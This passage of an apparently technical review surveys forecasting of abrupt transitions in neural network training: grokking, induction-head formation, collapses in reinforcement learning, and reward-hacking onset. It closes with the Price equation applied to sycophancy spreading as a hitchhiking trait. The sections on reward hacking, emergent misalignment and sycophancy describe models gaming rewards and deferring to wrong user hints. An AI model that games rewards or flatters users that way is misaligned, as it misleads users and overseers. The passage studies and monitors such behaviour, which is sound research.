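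Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm inside a network that had grokked. The network was a small transformer, the type used for language models, in which attention heads move information between positions in the input. It trained on 30% of the possible sums in addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. It soon memorized all of these sums, but it could not solve the others until about 10,000 updates into training.

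The finished network adds a and b in three steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a wave of frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so the sum wraps around at 113 automatically.
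3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

The network needs several waves because a single wave barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 is almost exactly one full turn away from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves were equally strong, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is off by 8 would score about 1.4. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies considerably worsened its performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

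They then applied the same removals to copies of the network saved during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the clock algorithm improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memorized answers.

| Phase | Updates | Loss on training sums | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
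|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Both ordinary scores stayed flat for 8,000 updates while the network replaced one method with another. The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights a little at every update. The clock algorithm needs smaller weights than memorized answers do, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok.

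These measures change during the plateau, but nobody knows in advance what level they will be at when the jump comes. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when it would happen. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) adds that earlier work does not adequately explain why a well-designed measure tracks grokking.

### Abrupt learning without memorization

Grokking requires a fixed set of examples that the network can memorize. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) removed this complication by training a one-layer transformer on 256 fresh examples at every step. In the main task, the network receives 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must copy the first number, then add each later number to the one before it, modulo 17. If the input starts 3, 5, 16, 2, the correct output starts 3, 8, 4, 1.

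The loss levelled off early and later dropped abruptly. During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong. It also tended to repeat numbers. Neighbouring numbers are the same about 6% of the time in correct answers, but within about 50 steps of training, they were the same around 80% of the time in the network's answers.

The same thing happened inside the network. A transformer represents each position in a sequence by a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow. Gopalani and Hu measured how closely the arrows for different output positions lined up, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way. This similarity rose to about 0.95, so the network barely distinguished between positions that needed different answers.

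To solve the task, the network has to attend to the right two numbers for each sum. Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of its attention on those two numbers. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. Between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved, it increased noticeably, while the repetition and the similarity decreased.

They tested whether attention was the bottleneck by changing it during training. When they multiplied the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6, and the network learned the task sooner. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition. In another experiment, they froze the attention weights and input representations from a finished network and retrained the rest from scratch, and the plateau almost disappeared. Doing the same with other parts of the finished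 network, such as the layer that processes each position after attention, left the plateau in place. These results are much better evidence that attention was the bottleneck than the early rise alone, which could have been a by-product of some other change.

The symptoms of the plateau vary with the task. In multi-digit addition, the partial solution is the first digit of the answer, which is the final carry. In a running-totals task, where neighbouring answers always differ, the network did not repeat consecutive numbers but still used only a few different ones. When the correct answer was the first number repeated throughout, the loss had no noticeable plateau, which may explain why networks start with repetition.

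Gopalani and Hu found some of this in larger language models too. They tested early copies of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, by having each generate eight tokens (words or parts of words) after each of 100 questions. The similarity between positions was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

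The results for language models cover repetition and similarity at the very beginning of training. They don't show that either one returns before a later jump in a particular skill. Attention progress would be harder to measure in language models, because ordinary text has no agreed list of the positions a model should attend to.

### The induction head and the head it depends on

Language models also develop a specific mechanism abruptly. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "red fox saw red". A model with an induction head will consider "fox" a likely next token, for the following reasons:

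1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "fox" now also contains the information that "red" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second "red" and searches for a position that "red" came before. It finds "fox".
3. The induction head copies "fox" and raises its probability as the next token.

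The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. It normally needs two layers, because the second step uses the first step's output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from a longer context. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. A gain of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability about 50% higher at the 500th position than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, so they are a good explanation of the jump but not an advance warning of it. The team had only about 15 saved copies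 of each large model from which to work out the order of events.

The previous-token head is a better candidate for a precursor. Olsson and colleagues tested its role by changing the network's design so that each position automatically received information from the one before. One-layer models then developed the ability, which they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that stage. Changing how the mechanism can form gives evidence about what had to be in place before the ability could appear.

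Removal experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes three models, each with about a billion active parameters, that continued random patterns with between 1% and 5% accuracy. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced that accuracy to almost zero. Removing the same number of random heads did no harm in two of the models but reduced accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3% in the third, so some of the damage in that model may not have been specific to previous-token heads.

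The jump may be abrupt because the parts of an induction head are of little use separately. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the mechanism into five computations in three groups, and attributes the sudden change to how the groups interact. The deep linear networks described earlier have plateaus for a similar reason.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Few studies have made comparable measurements during reinforcement learning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the finer details of this stage of training as largely unexplored. In theory, hidden progress should also occur during this stage, as in the plateaus between difficulty levels that Huang and colleagues analysed.

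The most detailed measurements come from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fitted simple formulas to identify the agent's plans from its internal activity, much as others had done for chess concepts in AlphaZero. Changing this activity made the agent take a longer route to the boxes in 90–99% of specially designed levels, so the plans affect what it does.

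The researchers also examined a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. The more clearly they could read its plans, the more extra levels it solved when they made it wait five steps before moving. But the plans and the benefit from waiting emerged together, so reading the plans gave no measurable advance warning of the benefit.

Some changes inside language models are steady during training. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 13 combinations of models, data and methods for training on right-or-wrong rewards. A straight line explained more than 70% of the variation over training for most weights, and for the log-probabilities of most tokens in a fixed set of texts. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. The team matched ordinary training 6.1 times faster by extrapolating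 the weights and regularly returning to real training.

During a plateau, a forecaster could extrapolate such a line, for example in the log-odds of a rare strategy. However, these runs did not have a long flat stretch followed by a jump. The texts also came from the model before training, so they would not include any strategy it never used at that point.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 copies of OLMo-2-1B saved as its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They could detect reasoning errors from the model's internal activity about equally well in every copy. They could tell early copies from late ones by the activity at the final answer, but hardly at all by the activity during the reasoning.

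A model may also learn while it receives no reward. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports such learning and compares it to Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats learned while exploring without a reward. But none of these studies tracks an internal quantity both through a long reward plateau that ends in a strategy shift and through plateaus that never end, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

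### Measures found after the fact

A more basic weakness of most progress measures is that researchers derived them from the finished circuit. Calculating the restricted loss at update 5,000 requires the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the final network. The 56 available frequencies form about 3.8 million possible sets of five.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, which can be measured without knowing the frequencies in advance. This concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when accuracy on new sums was already jumping. The total size of the weights fell earlier, during circuit formation, and anyone could have measured it. But that drop alone would have been hard to interpret, because weight decay can shrink weights without any new algorithm forming.

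Even looking for a few strong frequencies works only if one assumes the right kind of algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication use only a few frequencies if one first replaces each number by its logarithm. Without that step, they seem to use all frequencies at once, which had made them look impossible to interpret. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which equals 1. The measure for addition, applied to the original numbers, would have missed the few frequencies that such a network uses.

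Models trained on the same task can also learn different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found three to eight frequencies in small transformers, and that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

A circuit's parts may even change within a single run. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten saved copies of each of three language models. Induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training, but only about a third of the heads in the early or final circuit were in both. Some strong early heads faded and others took over later. Tracing only the final heads back through training would therefore have missed much of the early circuit. Xu also measured how varied each head's output was. For every final induction head in the sample,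 this measure was already raised at or before the first saved copy in which the head did its job. That is promising, but "at or before" includes cases with no lead time, and the saved copies were far apart.

A few measures require no knowledge of the solution: repetition, similarity, and Barak and colleagues' distance from the initial weights. Attention progress requires only the task definition, which determines which inputs each answer depends on. These general measures can show that a network is changing, but they do not identify what it is learning. Measures derived from a finished circuit can be reused on a similar model trained on the same task, provided that the model builds a similar circuit, but they are not available for a strategy that no earlier run has produced.

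## How far ahead have transitions in training been forecast?

Forecasting a transition from an internal measurement requires choosing an alarm level in advance, applying it to new runs, and counting the false alarms as well as the hits. Researchers have published many signals that move before a transition in training but have tested few of them this way. The best results so far come from small language models that learn to continue repeated text, where a forecaster predicted the transition in each run about 975 steps ahead. Most warnings in reinforcement learning are still rules of thumb.

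### Early oscillations in the loss

Grokking is an obvious target for forecasting because a network that has memorised its training examples may generalise soon or never. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to stop runs early if they would never generalise. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one run, the network memorised its examples within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to solve new ones.

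The training loss of networks that later grokked tended to oscillate near the start. Researchers measured this by filtering the slow trend out of the loss over the first 400 steps and calculating the variance of the rest. A map of this variance across all the settings looked similar to a map of the networks' accuracy on new problems after 10,000 steps.

A resemblance between two maps is weak evidence that oscillations can forecast grokking. The team set no threshold for making a forecast, and their method is meant to predict whether a network will grok, not when. The settings also differed from run to run, so the oscillations may have reflected little more than the learning rate and weight decay, which the engineer already knows. Runs with identical settings but different random seeds would have been a better test.

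### When the order of the batches matters

Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples. If the loss were a perfectly even slope, learning from batch A and then batch B would have the same result as learning from B and then A. On a curved surface, the first step changes the gradient for the second, so the order matters. The commutator defect measures how much it matters:

1. Starting from the current parameters, take a small step of size η on batch A and then one on batch B. Call the result θ_AB.
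2. Go back to the same starting point and take the steps in the opposite order. Call the result θ_BA.
3. Divide the distance between the two results by the product of the lengths of the two first steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the starting point.

Suppose a network has one parameter, the gradients for A and B are 2 and 1, the curvatures are 1 and 3, and η is 0.001. The order A, B moves the parameter by 0.002994, and the order B, A moves it by 0.002999. Dividing the difference, 0.000005, by the product of the first steps, 0.000002, gives a D of 2.5. If both curvatures were ten times as large, D would be 25.

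Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps and set an alarm for when it exceeded both 20 and ten times its initial level. Networks were trained on one of two tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (SCAN), or tracking how deeply a series of parentheses was nested. On SCAN, 12 of 13 networks grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the twelfth. On the parentheses task, it went off before grokking in all 15 networks that grokked. The lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

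These lead times are of limited use because the alarm does not reliably indicate when grokking will follow. On SCAN, the alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. In three runs on the parentheses task with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 each time, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

Xu fits a formula to the SCAN runs that sets the lead time equal to 0.149 times the grokking time to the power of 1.18. The formula explains 99% of the variance, but the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time. When alarms come very early, the lead time nearly equals the grokking time, so a close fit is almost guaranteed. For the slowest run, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the 115,000 steps the network took to grok.

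The false-alarm rate is also unknown. Xu trained six control networks without weight decay and lists zero false positives because none of them grokked. But a false positive would be an alarm in one of these networks, and Xu does not report how often that happened. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well above the tenfold part of the threshold. Shrinking gradients could also cause false alarms. In the one-parameter example, D doubles if both gradients halve and the curvature stays the same, and gradients tend to shrink once a network has memorised its examples.

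Xu's experiments on the cause of grokking are more convincing. Suppressing the parts of each update that lay outside the network's main direction of travel delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Amplifying the defect made grokking happen earlier on the parentheses task, had no effect on modular arithmetic, and had mixed effects on SCAN. The curvature therefore seems to be involved in the transition, even if it is a poor predictor of when the transition will happen.

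### Losses that start to move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed a different signal in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026). A new capability affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should begin to fluctuate together before their average falls. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of probe examples and record the loss on each of them at regular intervals.
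2. Over a sliding window of recent measurements, calculate the covariance of every pair of losses, which shows how strongly the two rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting table of covariances. Each eigenvalue is the strength of one independent pattern of joint movement. The variance of the eigenvalues is the spectral heat capacity.

Suppose there are four probe examples, each with a loss variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1 and the heat capacity is zero. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the heat capacity is 2.43. A companion measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active by dividing the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. In this example, it falls from 4 to about 1.2.

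The signal takes little compute, since it only requires running the model on the probe examples. Hennick and Corlouer found that it rose around known transitions in four settings: deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. But Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, points out that Hennick and Corlouer reported no lead times, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler signals.

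Losses can also move together while a model improves gradually, so a high heat capacity does not necessarily mean that a jump is coming. The probe examples must also involve the new behaviour for their losses to reveal it, but researchers do not know which examples to include for a strategy they have not anticipated.

*Spectral entropy*, which measures how evenly a set of eigenvalues is spread, has come closer to forecasting when a transition will happen. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) models the remaining time before grokking as proportional to the entropy's distance from a critical level raised to the power of 1.65, so halving the distance cuts the remaining time to about a third. The researchers fitted this formula to nine of ten runs and used it to predict the tenth, repeating the process until they had predicted every run. On average,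 the prediction first came within 20% of the true value about 12,000 steps before grokking.

A forecaster could not have used all of that lead time, because no one can know a prediction's error until the network groks. A prediction that drifts from far too high to far too low is also briefly correct in between. The formula left about 45% of the variation unexplained, and the researchers fitted it only to runs that grokked.

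*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) provides a fairer test because it includes runs that did not grok. It evaluates its alarm on new random seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and reports both lead times and false alarms. Lower thresholds gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. With only 12 runs that did not grok, one extra false alarm raises the measured false-alarm rate by more than eight percentage points.

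### Forecasts from the training settings

Some transitions depend so strongly on the training settings that a forecaster can predict their timing before the run begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did this for induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of texts per update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each text. The number of updates before induction heads begin to form is approximately

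U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

For a batch of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by 23% but increases tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many. Model size had no significant effect.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Because the settings varied so widely, the correlation could be this high even if individual forecasts were off by a fair amount. Repeating six of the settings with two more random seeds barely changed the timing.

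Whether induction heads form at all depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often a token reappeared after an earlier use and how often the same token followed it both times. According to their fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens are reappearances, the same token must follow at least about 37% of the time for induction heads to form, compared with about 89% if only 1% are. A forecaster could use this boundary to avoid waiting for a transition that the data cannot produce.

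Researchers have made similar forecasts for models that learn from their own answers, which can collapse into giving the same answer to everything. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) calculates how large a bonus for varied answers must be for a collapsed model to recover, and predicts 0.2431 for one type of reward. When the researchers slowly raised the bonus for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it recovered at that value or within one evaluation of it in all four runs. When they kept the bonus fixed, the model recovered at lower values than predicted, possibly because all the questions shared the same parameters.

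*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* checks its collapse forecasts for each combination of settings and counts a forecast as correct if the predicted and observed chances of collapse are on the same side of 50%. Some errors arose because training changed how strongly the problems influenced each other, while the theory assumed this influence stayed fixed.

All these forecasts are the same for every run with the same settings, so they cannot be used to predict which of two such runs will change first. The formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to the cheese task has the same limitation.

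### A forecast for each run

Howe tried to predict this difference. He trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random seeds on text from an artificial language in which each token influences the next, with some passages repeated at varying distances. He counted a network as having learned to copy once its advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats means giving the right token about 7.4 times the probability.

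The warning signal was the previous-token head, which an induction head depends on. Howe counted a warning when such a head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10, meaning that it directed about 10% of its attention to the preceding token. The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the warning came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975, or about 15% of the time the networks took to learn.

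The alarms came in almost the same order as the transitions, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss achieved the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run its alarm came 25 steps too late, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to favor it. A signal can therefore have a high correlation even if it only detects a transition already in progress. The early, gradual improvement in copying did not help forecast the transition, since the correlation between their timings was −0.03.

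Howe used the first 15 networks to work out how wide a prediction interval must be to contain 90% of transitions. The resulting 300-step interval contained the transition in all of the other 15. Before training began, the range of earlier runs alone would have been enough to predict a transition between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrowed that 1,750-step interval to 300 steps, but only about 975 steps before the transition.

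To count false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten received text without repeated passages, so they had nothing to learn it from, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None of them set off the alarm. Howe used these networks because an ordinary run without a transition might have had one with more training.

Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new set-ups. The first test used wider networks and text with less repetition, and all ten transitions fell within the predicted interval. The second used a new artificial language, and nine out of ten did. Each test also included three networks that could not learn to copy, and none of them caused a false alarm.

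### When the precursor misleads

The absence of false alarms depended on the language. In the original language, a previous-token head is useful only if passages repeat, so networks trained without repetition gained nothing by forming one. Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token depends on both the current and the previous token, which makes previous-token heads useful even in a network that will never learn to copy. There, the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, between steps 650 and 4,400.

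Before running this test, Howe had planned a revised alarm that required a previous-token head and the first signs of copying to appear in the same evaluation. Signs of copying alone would not have been enough, because they appeared prematurely in two of the ten networks that later learned to copy. The combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked networks. In the ten that learned to copy, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before the transition, and the alarms came in the same order as the transitions.

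The interval of 825 to 1,125 steps between alarm and transition also depended on the overall speed of learning. Halving the learning rate made the interval 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The interval had held in the first two tests because neither changed the speed of learning much.

Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the transition. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap between alarm and transition with a multiple of the alarm time, predicting the transition at about 1.19 times the alarm time, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times. For an alarm at step 5,000, the predicted transition would be at about step 5,950, with an interval from step 5,550 to step 6,800. In a third test, with a new learning rate, all five transitions fell within the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time.

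The multiple works across more settings, but it is less precise. In the original 30 networks, the alarm typically came at about step 5,500, which gives a forecast interval nearly 1,400 steps wide, only slightly narrower than the full range of 1,750 steps in which those networks learned to copy. The rule also counts from the first step of training, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. It is unclear how to adapt the rule to that case, because nobody knows why the alarm should come at about 84% of the way to the transition.

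### Signals that failed

Before this work on language models, Howe tested several signals on 466 grokking runs, and most of the signals failed when the conditions changed. The total size of the weights predicted grokking well in ordinary runs. When Howe held that size at a level where ordinary networks never generalise, some networks grokked anyway, and the median lead time fell to zero. A forecaster that combined several measurements had given 10,400 steps of warning, but it failed in the same way because it had avoided false alarms by relying on the measurements that the change disrupted.

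After the change, a direct measure of how well the network's internal activity represented the task still gave up to 16,400 steps of warning. However, it was prone to false alarms in networks that had learned part of the solution but could not use it. In one set of arithmetic runs, these networks appeared to have made more progress than those about to generalise, and Howe found no signal that kept the false-alarm rate below 5%.

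Another signal used only the eigenvalues of the network's activity and did not need the right answers. It initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms in new runs, and further analysis showed that it had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training. This result is a reason to be cautious about the spectral heat capacity and similar measures, which nobody has tested as strictly.

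The language-model results cover one capability, in small networks trained on artificial text, and Howe knew the precursor from earlier research. Public language models offer some support at a larger scale. In seven series of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, previous-token heads formed before the models learned to copy. But each model has only one run, and the five Pythia models all learned to copy at about the same point, so these models can't be used to test whether the method predicts differences between runs. Howe also notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a company training its largest model has no blocked copies of it to use for counting false alarms.

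### Warnings before a collapse in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, engineers mostly want to know whether a run is about to collapse. The advice to watch for signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*. It recommends intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. It also treats these changes as warnings:

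- The spread of rewards between attempts at the same problem falls to zero.
- The divergence between the model and its starting version (a measure of how far their answer probabilities differ) rises above about 0.5.
- The size of the gradient jumps.
- More of the model's outputs break the required format.

A model's behaviour can change before any of its scores do. Verma trained a search agent with four versions of a reward that treated accuracy, cost and other goals separately. The number of searches and page visits per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests raising an alarm when this number reaches 1.5 times its normal level, but calls this a rule of thumb for these runs.

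The guide gives no false-alarm rate for any of these rules, and some of its results suggest that the rate could be substantial. In one group of runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement, and Verma warns against comparing entropy values between tasks. Some of the signs are also hard to separate from the failure itself. For example, once all attempts at a task earn the same reward, the agent has already stopped learning from it.

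*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports one of the few scored tests of such a warning. Wang trained language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and added a small reward for how well they predicted their next observation. When every attempt at a task fails, the attempts differ mainly in their prediction rewards, and the training method, GRPO, magnifies those differences by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Four failed attempts with prediction rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 produce practically the same update as four with 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The models learned to repeat actions with predictable results, and their success rate fell to about zero.

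Wang's alarm goes off when entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set these thresholds using four runs that collapsed, then applied the rule once to 14 other runs of 150 steps each. The alarm went off before all three collapses in those runs, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. It also went off in one of the 11 runs that did not collapse. That run later scored slightly below an ordinary one, so the alarm may have detected a milder problem.

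Entropy alone would have done much worse. It fell to 0.095 in one run that was doing well and to 0.094 in another that never collapsed. In a third, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. A simple alarm for entropy below 0.10 would have gone off in all three, although Verma's version might have ignored a dip lasting fewer than ten steps. The third run is especially relevant to strategy shifts because entropy fell before an improvement rather than a collapse.

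Wang's rule applies only to this reward because it relies on prediction accuracy. Its length condition also comes close to measuring the failure itself, since an agent that uses all the available steps has usually not finished the task. In two runs of a larger model that learned to predict observations without being rewarded for it, training collapsed in a different way that the rule could not detect.

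Researchers have also begun to forecast reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes a model for signs that it has learned what the reward measures and how to exploit it. Averaged over runs, the resulting score passed 0.35 near step 124, and hacking reached 25% near step 164. The score also contained information about future hacking that the current amount of hacking did not. But 0.35 is a descriptive threshold, and a 40-step lead between two averages does not show how much warning any one run would have given.

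The lead time also depends on what counts as the start of hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this dependence by calculating the start under 12 pairs of thresholds and using the most common answer. Five authors then checked the results without knowing which parts of the runs they were looking at.

*SimHack* (2026) aims to predict, before a run begins, when hacking will start, as Aoyama and colleagues did for induction heads. It forecasts a range of possible times with their probabilities, because runs with the same settings can start hacking at different steps. The model's initial hacking rate is not enough to make the forecast, because changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate can greatly alter what follows.

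### How the methods compare

The table lists the main signals and the most favourable reported evidence for each. A quiet run is one in which the predicted transition never happened.

| Method | Predicted event | Warning time | Alarms in quiet runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Whether a network groks | Up to thousands of steps | Not reported |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Grokking | 200–112,000 steps | Not reported |
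| Spectral heat capacity (Hennick and Corlouer) | Four known types of transition | Not reported | Not reported |
| Spectral entropy (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*) | Time of grokking | About 12,000 steps, judged afterwards | Not reported |
| Batch and context size (Aoyama and colleagues) | Time when induction heads form | Before training | Does not apply |
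| Previous-token head, simple language (Howe) | Copying | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Previous-token head, harder language (Howe) | Copying | Not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token head and early copying, harder language (Howe) | Copying | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |
| Entropy, reward spread and divergence (Verma) | Collapse | 30–100 steps | Not reported |
| Entropy, prediction accuracy and episode length (Wang) | One type of collapse | 13–73 steps | 1 of 11 |
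| Probes for exploitation of the reward (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*) | Reward hacking | About 40 steps | Not reported |

The warning times cannot be compared directly, because a training step in a small arithmetic network takes far less computation than one in a language model. The reinforcement learning rows concern either a collapse or the spread of reward hacking, and none covers a test on long reward plateaus, some of which end in a new strategy while others never end.

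Too few runs without a shift have been tested to show that these alarms would be reliable when shifts are rare. Howe's correctly chosen alarms never went off in 33 blocked networks, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, if only one run in a hundred had a shift, at best about one alarm in ten would be right. Wang's single alarm in 11 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 40%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 quiet runs with no alarms. Howe trained his networks on one consumer graphics card, so a test of that size is feasible for small models, but not for a model that a company trains only once.

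## Can unwanted strategies be forecast during reinforcement learning?

An unwanted strategy can spread during training even if the reward never favours it directly, as long as it is more common among high-reward attempts than among the rest. In 1970, George Price published an equation that describes such side effects in natural selection, and researchers now apply it to language models.

### The Price equation

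Let s be the amount of a trait in an attempt, and let ω be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is always 1. The trait's average level T then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term, selection, is the covariance between ω and s, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The second term, transmission, is the average change in the trait within the attempts, weighted by ω.

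Suppose a model answers a question that comes with a user's hint, and it is equally likely to make any of four attempts, three of which are correct. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the update raises the probability of the three correct attempts equally.

| Attempt | Correct | Follows the hint (s) | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
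| A | yes | 1 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| B | yes | 1 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| C | yes | 0 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| D | no | 0 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |

The average of ω times s is 0.6, and the product of their averages is 0.5, so the covariance of ω and s is 0.1. B and C received the same reward, but hint-following still rises from 50% to 60% because the only wrong attempt ignored the hint.

The transmission term is zero here because whether an answer follows the hint doesn't depend on which version of the model produces it. The term can matter when s is a measurement of the model's internal activity. If the update also lowered that measurement for attempt A from 1 to 0.9, transmission would be 1.2 × (−0.1)/4 = −0.03, and the trait would rise by only 0.07.

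When the trait is the use of one strategy, the selection term reduces to the replicator equation's p(1 − p) times a difference in fitness. The Price equation is more general because it requires only a way to score the trait, not a list of the competing strategies.

### Traits that spread without a reward

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the equation for reinforcement learning and call the side effect trait hitchhiking. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the reward has no flaws.

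In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. They measured sycophancy on 512 separate questions by changing one wrong hint to another and checking whether the model's answer changed with it.

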